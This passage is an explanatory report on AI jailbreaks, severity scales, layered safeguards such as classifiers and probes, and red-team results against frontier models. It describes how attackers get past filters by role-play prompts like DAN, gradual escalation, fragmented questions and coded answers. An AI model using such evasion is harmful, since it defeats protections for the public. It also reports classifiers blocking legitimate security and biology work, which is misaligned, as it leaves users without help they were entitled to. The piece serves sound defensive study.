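# Industry standards for assessing and preventing AI jailbreaks, and jailbreak bounty programmes

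## What a jailbreak is and how AI developers guard against one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards, so that the model does something the developer wanted it to refuse. In some jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules. In others, the user disguises the request with code words or odd spellings, or builds up to it slowly over a long conversation. *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 primer in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives two well-known examples. One is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that told ChatGPT to ignore its safety rules. The other is Crescendo, a chain of harmless-looking questions that, according to Microsoft, could defeat safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

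How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak of such a model could let anyone use that skill. Developers train their models to refuse such work and surround them with automated filters. They also attack their own systems before release, and many pay outsiders who report jailbreaks, through bounty programmes modelled on those in the software industry. Common standards for this work are new. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released its first scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is in November 2026 and is taking comments on it until 21 December.

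### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and software flaws

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines a jailbreak as "user-provided input intended to circumvent safety constraints". The words "user-provided" distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which somebody hides hostile instructions in content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for a user. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker as in a jailbreak, so banning their account would achieve nothing.

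A model that resists prompt injection will not necessarily resist jailbreaks, or vice versa. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions against AI models, measures the two separately. Google's models did best on prompt injection in its December 2026 results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for the weakest model, which was made by Nvidia. On jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, a 5.7% chance of breaking in one attempt, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Argon and Neon are different models, so the contrast between Google's prompt injection and jailbreak results is suggestive at most.

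Security professionals tend to compare jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends the comparison to them. It works well for deciding which findings are urgent, but less well for repairs. An ordinary software flaw is in an identifiable part of the code, and correcting that part removes the flaw. A jailbreak exploits tendencies that a model learned in training. The usual fix is to train the model or the filters around it further, but a new wording may then work again. Results also vary by chance, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on a retry. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

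A successful jailbreak does not mean that anyone has broken into a computer. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique. While a jailbroken chatbot produces text, a jailbroken agent with access to customer records or company software can do more, depending on the permissions its operator has given it.

### One request, layer by layer

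When a user tries to jailbreak a hosted model into helping with ransomware, several safeguards can keep the user from getting a useful answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists these safeguards, and the Forum's member companies typically use them together because each has known gaps.

The first safeguard is at the account level, where a developer can verify identities and reserve the riskiest capabilities for approved customers. These checks assess the user rather than the prompt, which is useful in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a tester hired by the system's owner may send the same request. Anthropic explains in a follow-up post on its safeguards that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a filter cannot determine from the prompt. Account checks fail when the wrong person gains access to an approved account, and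 a banned user may open another account.

Next, a safety classifier called an input classifier checks the prompt. Safety classifiers are separate automated systems, often smaller language models, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The main model has not answered yet, so the input classifier has to estimate from the prompt alone whether the exchange will lead to a harmful answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who got past input classifiers by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments and scattering them through a longer text. The model then reassembled the question.

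If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse. Developers teach refusal after the main training run, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards preferred answers. The model can use the whole conversation and is usually more capable than the classifiers around it. But according to the Forum's report, this training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, so a rephrased request, or one cut into small steps, can still draw it out. Patching every new trick may also make the model decline legitimate medical questions. Some developers add probes at this stage, which are very simple classifiers that work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Probes take little compute to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version.

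The output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. It only has to detect harmful text, not the trick in the prompt that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the original design, in which the output classifier handled many common jailbreaks and the input classifier was meant to catch attempts to get round it. Disguised answers defeat this design. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got models to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer meant little without the question. They therefore use a classifier that checks the question and answer together. In their tests, attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as under the older design.

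Monitoring takes place after an exchange ends. Developers search their logs for patterns of misuse, and human reviewers look at cases that the automated systems flagged but could not settle. Developers can compare many conversations or accounts only at this stage. This comparison matters because, according to the Forum's report, attackers can get past classifiers by splitting a harmful project into innocent-seeming pieces or spreading it over several accounts. But by then the user already has the answer, so a ban, or in severe cases a report to the police, can only limit what happens next. Human review is also slow, and keeping logs raises privacy objections.

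A developer has to test the assembled system as well as its parts, because the attacks that different filters miss are related. If three filters each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three. But the attackers whom Cunningham and colleagues studied combined a fragmented question with a disguised answer when they had to, and so beat the input and output classifiers with a single prompt.

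These safeguards all depend on the developer running the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own hardware without the account checks, outer classifiers or logs.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Classifiers make mistakes, so developers choose whether to lean towards blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking the safety margin. In Anthropic's terms, a minor jailbreak gets the model to do something within that margin, which the classifier would have blocked but which was unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else. When that behaviour is harmful, Anthropic usually rates the severity low to moderate, because the attacker cannot do much with a single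 behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests.

Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Sharma and colleagues require a technique to work consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The non-profit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), requires more than three quarters. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for attacks that elicit reasonably detailed answers to all eight of their test questions. A technique that works consistently on 60% of questions meets only the first definition, so a claim that testers found no universal jailbreak means little without the cut-off they used.

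Developers emphasise universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. An attacker who needs a model's help to build a weapon or break into a company's network needs it at most of those steps. If a project has ten such steps, a technique that gets a usable answer 60% of the time gets all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, the figure is about 60%. The real gap is smaller, because attackers can retry or find some steps in a textbook, and a technique that works on one step is more likely to work on the next. Still, someone with only narrow jailbreaks must find a new one for each obstacle, and every attempt gives the monitoring team another chance to notice.

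A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. Anthropic's draft for scoring jailbreaks allows a higher rating when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* goes further, arguing that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains remain dangerous. It cites the alleged narrow jailbreak that led the US government to act against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic classed that finding as minor. It had a commercial interest in doing so, but it supported the judgement with tests in which weaker models produced the same results.

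### Attack success and false positives

Two numbers describe most safeguards: the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block.

For a given classifier, a developer can usually improve one only by worsening the other. Take 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and come with a jailbreak, and assume that the model answers whatever the classifier lets through. The figures are invented:

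| Classifier setting | Harmful requests blocked | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 of 100 | 20% | 50 of 99,900 (0.05%) |
| Strict | 95 of 100 | 5% | 400 of 99,900 (0.4%) |

The strict setting blocks 15 more harmful requests and 350 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, about four in five blocked requests are now harmless.

A better classifier can resist more jailbreaks while refusing less real traffic. The 2025 version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 38,000 of every ten million requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that its successor refused 0.05%, or 5,000 of every ten million, and held up better against human attackers than any other system they tried.

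A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so some tests count refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to harmful ones. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a related subject and reports both results.

Attack success rates from different sources are hard to compare, partly because they allow different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be about 59%. Measuring success also requires deciding what counts as a harmful answer. Jailbreaks often make a model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Cunningham and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4 drop from 74.2% correct to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. They count an answer as harmful only if it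 meets at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an answer from the same model without safeguards. Most large tests leave this judgement to another language model, which also makes mistakes. MLCommons reports that the judge in an early version of its jailbreak test had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%.

### What a standard could fix

"Standard" can mean four things in this field, one of which is a method for testing a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations distinguishes benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model and score the answers automatically, from red-teaming, in which authorised people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also distinguishes tests of what a model can do without its safeguards from tests of how well the safeguards hold.

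Judging whether a model resists jailbreaks well enough requires a standard to compare its test results against. FAR.AI set one in July 2026 with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of publicly known attacks that any leading model should withstand. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, so failing it shows that a model is weak, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

Severity scales rate individual jailbreaks. One example is the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* likens to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score software flaws. A model can do well on a benchmark and still have a critical jailbreak, since the jailbreak may use a method that the benchmark does not include.

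Rules for reporting and response set out whom the finder of a jailbreak should tell, what protection the finder has, how fast the developer must act and which other companies are told. In an early example, described on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks.

Four bodies do much of this work:

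- The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the industry supports. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its severity scale would therefore apply to its own members' products.
- MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks for machine learning, among them the AILuminate tests of safety and jailbreak resistance.
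- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce and tests both models and their safeguards.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's counterpart. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, names it and CAISI among the outside partners with which developers test models before release.

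## How safety classifiers block harmful requests

Developers train safety classifiers on examples, much as an email provider trains a spam filter. But real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, and people disguise them. Anthropic therefore writes down what a classifier should block and has a language model produce the examples. Sharma and colleagues described this method in January 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues published a version that needs much less computing power a year later.

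### From written rules to a trained classifier

The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list forbidden and permitted content in ordinary language. The chemical weapons constitution forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. It permits lists of common medications, explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential, because without it the classifier refuses too many harmless questions.

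A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests that fall under each rule, with both harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. It also gives a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asks it to invent new attacks, some of which run over several messages. Finally, Anthropic adds ordinary, harmless requests and answers, which it gets from contractors and not from its customers' conversations.

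The developers then fine-tune a language model on the examples, meaning they continue training an existing model until it does this one job well. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers caught more jailbreaks when they were larger or were trained on more examples or more kinds of disguise. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again. The method's weakness is that the examples are synthetic and draw heavily on previously described techniques. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

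### Checking an answer while the model writes it

The input classifier classifies the whole prompt once. Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to set up a code, because the 2025 output classifier could not interpret coded answers.

Checking outputs is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. An answer might score 0.05 through two paragraphs of general chemistry, 0.4 when a restricted chemical appears and 0.8 when quantities follow. With a threshold of 0.5, the user would see the general chemistry, but the system would cut the answer off when the quantities began.

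In training, each example answer has one label, *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier gives a probability *p* after every token, and training reduces the sum of this penalty over all the tokens:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near the label and grows very large when the classifier gives the wrong label a probability close to 1. Once deployed, the system cannot undo a decision to stop, so only the highest probability so far matters. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually switched from scoring each token separately to scoring this running maximum. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable.

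The surrounding software also has to stop an answer promptly once a classifier flags it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, enough for a substantial paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The team at first mistook the result for a universal jailbreak.

The developers also have to choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit was that refusals could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on multi-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The developers of an earlier prototype put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of limiting refusals, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

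### What the 2025 classifiers stopped

To test the later, more usable version, the team assembled jailbreaks for ten questions about chemical weapons, combining published techniques, attacks from its own red-teaming, and text changes such as ciphers and translation. It discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, because blocking an attack that would have failed anyway doesn't show that a classifier works. The main results come from 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

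These attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own refusal training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is a net difference of 19 conversations, so another sample could easily have given a figure a third higher or lower. The increase was larger on questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, including for harmless conversations.

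A smaller comparison shows which safeguards did the work. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the prompts that human red-teamers had sent to the prototype and replayed them against different configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Training in refusal | about 14% |
| Training in refusal and an input classifier | 2% |
| Training in refusal and both classifiers | 0.5% |

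Even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers, probably because the red-teamers had changed many questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous. The input classifier made the most difference, and refusal training made little. But the 2% and 0.5% figures came from the prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic. A later system with the same subject coverage did even better while refusing about 1.74% of traffic, although the red-teamers had not designed their attacks against it.

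Both tests used prompts written in advance. A real attacker can change a blocked prompt and try again, so these rates are best read as measures of resistance to known techniques and combinations of them.

### How the second version became cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues first introduced a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It took 50% more compute to run than their rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

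They then split the work between two classifiers. A small one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. If the large classifier uses one unit of computation per exchange and the small one uses a third of a unit, checking 100 exchanges with the large classifier alone takes 100 units. The two-stage system takes about 43 units, with 33 for the small classifier and 10 for the large one, which checks only about a tenth of the exchanges. Newer underlying models and more efficient software reduced the computation further.

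Most of the remaining computing overhead came from the small classifier, so the team replaced it with a probe, which reuses the main model's activations. The team estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Probes are easy to train badly. For example, two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that paragraph, because half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's score at that token, so low-scoring openings have almost no effect on training but confident false alarms have a large one. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not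 trigger the probe by itself.

They tested the result on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human red-teamers whose attempts were not used in training. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, almost as good a result as that of a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to miss different attacks. The team chose how to weight the two scores using the test data, which usually makes a result look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well. The 1.4% is not comparable with the earlier figure of under 5% because the attacks were different.

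In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. It refuses only about one in 110 of these exchanges. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the larger classifier, so saving compute this way depends on a sensitive probe.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
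|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest gains were in cost and in resistance to human attackers. If the 2025 design still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add a little under 1%. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, so much of the difference seems to come from where the developers set the thresholds and which subjects the classifiers covered. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

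OpenAI also used two stages in 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but divided them differently. For biology, a fast classifier checked whether an exchange was about the subject, and a second classifier that needed more compute examined only the exchanges that were. A student's biology homework question would therefore go to the second stage. Anthropic's first stage is meant to pass on only exchanges that look like an attempt to get something harmful. It should send fewer ordinary biology questions for a second check, but recognising a harmful attempt is harder than recognising a topic.

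### Fable 5's four categories of cybersecurity work

Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. In cybersecurity, by contrast, defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers, so the rules are harder to write. For Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
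| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
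| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited category includes some activities that can be lawful. Defenders regularly practise hiding from security software and moving data out of a network, to test whether their own systems detect it. Anthropic still prohibits both because they appear often in real attacks and could do great harm.

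Anthropic allows Fable 5 to find software flaws that many other models could also find, because it believes this helps defenders more than attackers. It tries to block only the discovery of flaws those models could not find. But a classifier cannot determine from a request to "check this code" which flaws Fable 5 will find. This is probably one reason Anthropic needs a wide safety margin here, and it gave Fable 5 a wider one than any earlier model. The classifier it retrained after the June suspension blocked an even larger number of routine coding requests.

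A blocked request can still get an answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the system sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Rerouting makes false positives less disruptive because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so a developer can set stricter thresholds than customers would otherwise accept. But the weaker answer may be useless to someone whose work needs the stronger model.

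Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers with rerouting turned off, so that a block ended the attempt. Fable 5 made no progress on four sets of hacking tasks. According to Anthropic's notes on the evaluations, one set required a working attack on the Firefox browser and another involved reproducing known vulnerabilities. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these tests, so the results show that the classifiers recognise undisguised hacking but don't measure how well they resist jailbreaks. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. This is a better test of resistance, but it is limited because a developer can train against public techniques and real attacks often run over many messages.

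### Narrowing the blocks

Fable 5's biology classifier was even broader at launch and blocked almost every biology question. Biology has the same dual-use problem. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request for help with such work could look like a request for help with a poison. Anthropic chose to release the model with a crude filter rather than hold it back for weeks or months while it built a better one.

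Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision that followed in August. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change weakened protection, if at all.

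The cybersecurity classifiers followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, and the old system blocked some of these requests on purpose. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

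### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose that a classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, the rate to which Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers on WildChat, and that one request in 100,000 is harmful, which is an invented figure. Of 100,000 requests, 99,999 are harmless, and the classifier blocks about 100 of them. Even if it also blocks the one harmful request, about 99% of its blocks are mistaken.

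Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% still leaves about 50 mistaken blocks for each correct one, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. For half of all blocks to be correct, the rate would have to fall to 0.001%, a hundredth of the original 0.1%. A more sensitive classifier would not help, since this one already catches every harmful request.

A single block is weak evidence that a user means harm, so a developer that banned people after one block would mostly ban innocent users. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence but still not proof, because a security researcher may trigger the same classifier many times a day.

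The average rate also reveals little about which users are blocked by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 requests concern computer security and all 100 mistaken blocks fall on them. People who work in security then have one in ten of their harmless requests blocked, while everybody else has none blocked. Mistakes were also uneven in Anthropic's own tests. The 2025 classifiers made more mistakes on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

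Anthropic's figure of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues report, because a session can contain many requests. If each session contains 50 requests and each request has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 5% of sessions will include a block. Fable 5's broader rules also make the two figures harder to compare.

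Systems that only flag conversations for later review can tolerate more mistakes than systems that block them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a flagging system, running since June 2026, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after answering. On Fable 5, it finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, there would be about 1,000 mistaken flags for each harmful conversation. Blocking every flagged conversation would therefore interrupt far too many people, but the flags can still narrow down what reviewers look at, especially if they start with the high-priority cases.

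### Do classifiers obstruct defenders?

Security professionals complain that the classifiers obstruct the people they are supposed to protect. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a software engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix with a single line of code. The cyber safeguards then stopped the work and referred him to an exemption programme. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights are publicly available. His blog post about it received more than 500 points on the programmers' forum Hacker News, so the complaint evidently resonated with readers, although votes do not measure how often such blocks happen.

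Incident responders have had similar problems. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes safety filters hindering the investigation of real attacks, with Claude refusing to read another AI agent's code. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so if the filters treated that work as an attack, they misclassified it by the company's own standard.

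The engineer's case is harder to judge because he did not name the Claude model he was using. Looking for simple flaws in one's own code is low-risk dual use at most, and Fable 5.1 has been allowed to find vulnerabilities since September, two months before his post. The block may have been a mistake, or his model may have had older or stricter rules. Anthropic's usage policy, as Cornelißen points out, does not forbid security research on systems that the user owns or operates, and a block does not in itself mean that the user broke the rules. The engineer is therefore protected from punishment, although the block left his code unchecked.

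Because a prompt alone does not show who is asking, Anthropic offers defenders other ways to access its models' cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes two. Through the Cyber Verification Program, vetted security teams get Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models. The company is also building Mythos 5 into security products. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. A customer of such a product might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask the model for an exploit.

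Limiting the model's output is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about a user's intent. A patch helps the code's owner much more than it helps an attacker, so the AI developer needs to know less about who is asking. Some risk remains because a patch can reveal where the flaw was, and Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build exploits from patches.

These options suit large organisations best. Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, was open only to Enterprise customers when Mythos 5 was added in August. Someone investigating an ongoing attack has little time to apply for verification, and a programmer working alone may not think it worth the trouble. The complaint is largely justified for these people. Their number is unknown, because the only public evidence is individual cases and Anthropic's own percentages. But the 60% reduction in September suggests that the earlier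 rules blocked much work that Anthropic later decided was safe enough to allow.

### Why classifiers cannot protect downloadable models

Classifiers are separate from a model's weights, so a downloaded copy of the model doesn't include them. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same weights with different safeguards.

A person who runs the model can also leave out the probes and the system that sends blocked requests to an older model. Probes read the model's internal activations, but they are small additional programs. Refusal training remains in the weights, but it stopped only 14% of jailbreaks by itself in the 2025 test, and someone who has the weights can remove it by training the model further.

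A company that hosts an open-weight model can add classifiers to its own service, but it cannot make other hosts do so, and a user with enough hardware can run the model without a host. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 had a harmless purpose, but an attacker whom Claude had blocked could have made the same switch.

Open-weight models also affect what it makes sense to block in other models. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 was to block vulnerability finding only where other widely available models could not match it. Once anyone can download a model that finds a given type of flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mainly inconveniences defenders.

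## How long safeguards hold against expert attackers

Real attackers change their approach each time they are blocked, so developers also let specialist teams attack their systems for hours or weeks. The UK AI Security Institute has run such tests with most leading developers since about 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

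The institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the team's results, Xander Davies adds that the technique has to help a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, not just get it to say one offensive thing. Models jailbroken by the institute gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

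Davies's team eventually broke every system it tested, so he compares systems by how long each one took to break.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
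| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the ten-minute test, an expert found a publicly known jailbreak and applied it. Breaking the later system took more than seven hours because the team had to develop a new jailbreak. Both times measure how long it took to get the model to comply with a high proportion of requests it had been trained to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

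The institute does not name the two systems, which may come from different developers. The better-defended of two leading systems was much harder to break than an earlier one, but the roughly 40-fold difference does not show that any single company's models, or the industry as a whole, improved by that much.

The second row of the table shows why a model can look secure in its developer's report and then have jailbreaks posted on social media within a day. Developers often build classifiers for one subject, but people who post jailbreaks can choose another. Biological misuse is also easier to block than many other harms because fewer harmless requests resemble it. Even within a defended subject, the institute found malicious requests that a model answered without any jailbreak.

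The institute attributes the differences between developers mostly to how much work each put into its defences, and to which of its models got the best defences. These differences persisted. AI Frontiers describes research, published by August 2026, that combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The institute broke models with downloadable weights much faster than well-defended closed models, but in about the same time as closed models with weaker defences. A summary published with Davies's talk calls models with downloadable weights 15 times easier to break than closed systems, but that ratio would not apply to weakly defended closed systems.

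The institute found that more capable models were slightly better at resisting attacks. Davies says some people in the field used to expect that a more capable model would recognise when somebody was trying to trick it. To test this, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for a little under a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

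This figure is narrower than the hours in the table because it covers only the average success rate of a selected set of attacks, and Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The figure is still good evidence against relying on smarter models to resist jailbreaks without other safeguards. Greater capability can even help the attacker if the main model understands a disguised request that a weaker classifier cannot.

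### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards against cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

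OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and says they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model's general release in July, describes several rounds of testing with the institute. After each round, OpenAI improved the system in response to the reported jailbreaks. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

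The testers had far more information than a criminal would. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the safety monitor, a language model that decides whether to block an answer. They also saw the classifiers' labels in real time, so they knew which safeguard had caught each failed attempt. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

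Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system for over a month, with similar access. An attack had to produce forbidden output on multiple examples to count as universal. OpenAI then ran the successful attacks on longer hacking tasks to see which ones mattered most. It says it fixed everything these four teams found before launch.

OpenAI's automated search shows how a developer can separate a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards from one that is actually useful. The company spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on the search, equivalent to running one graphics processor of the reference type for about 80 years. It then tested the best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

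| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
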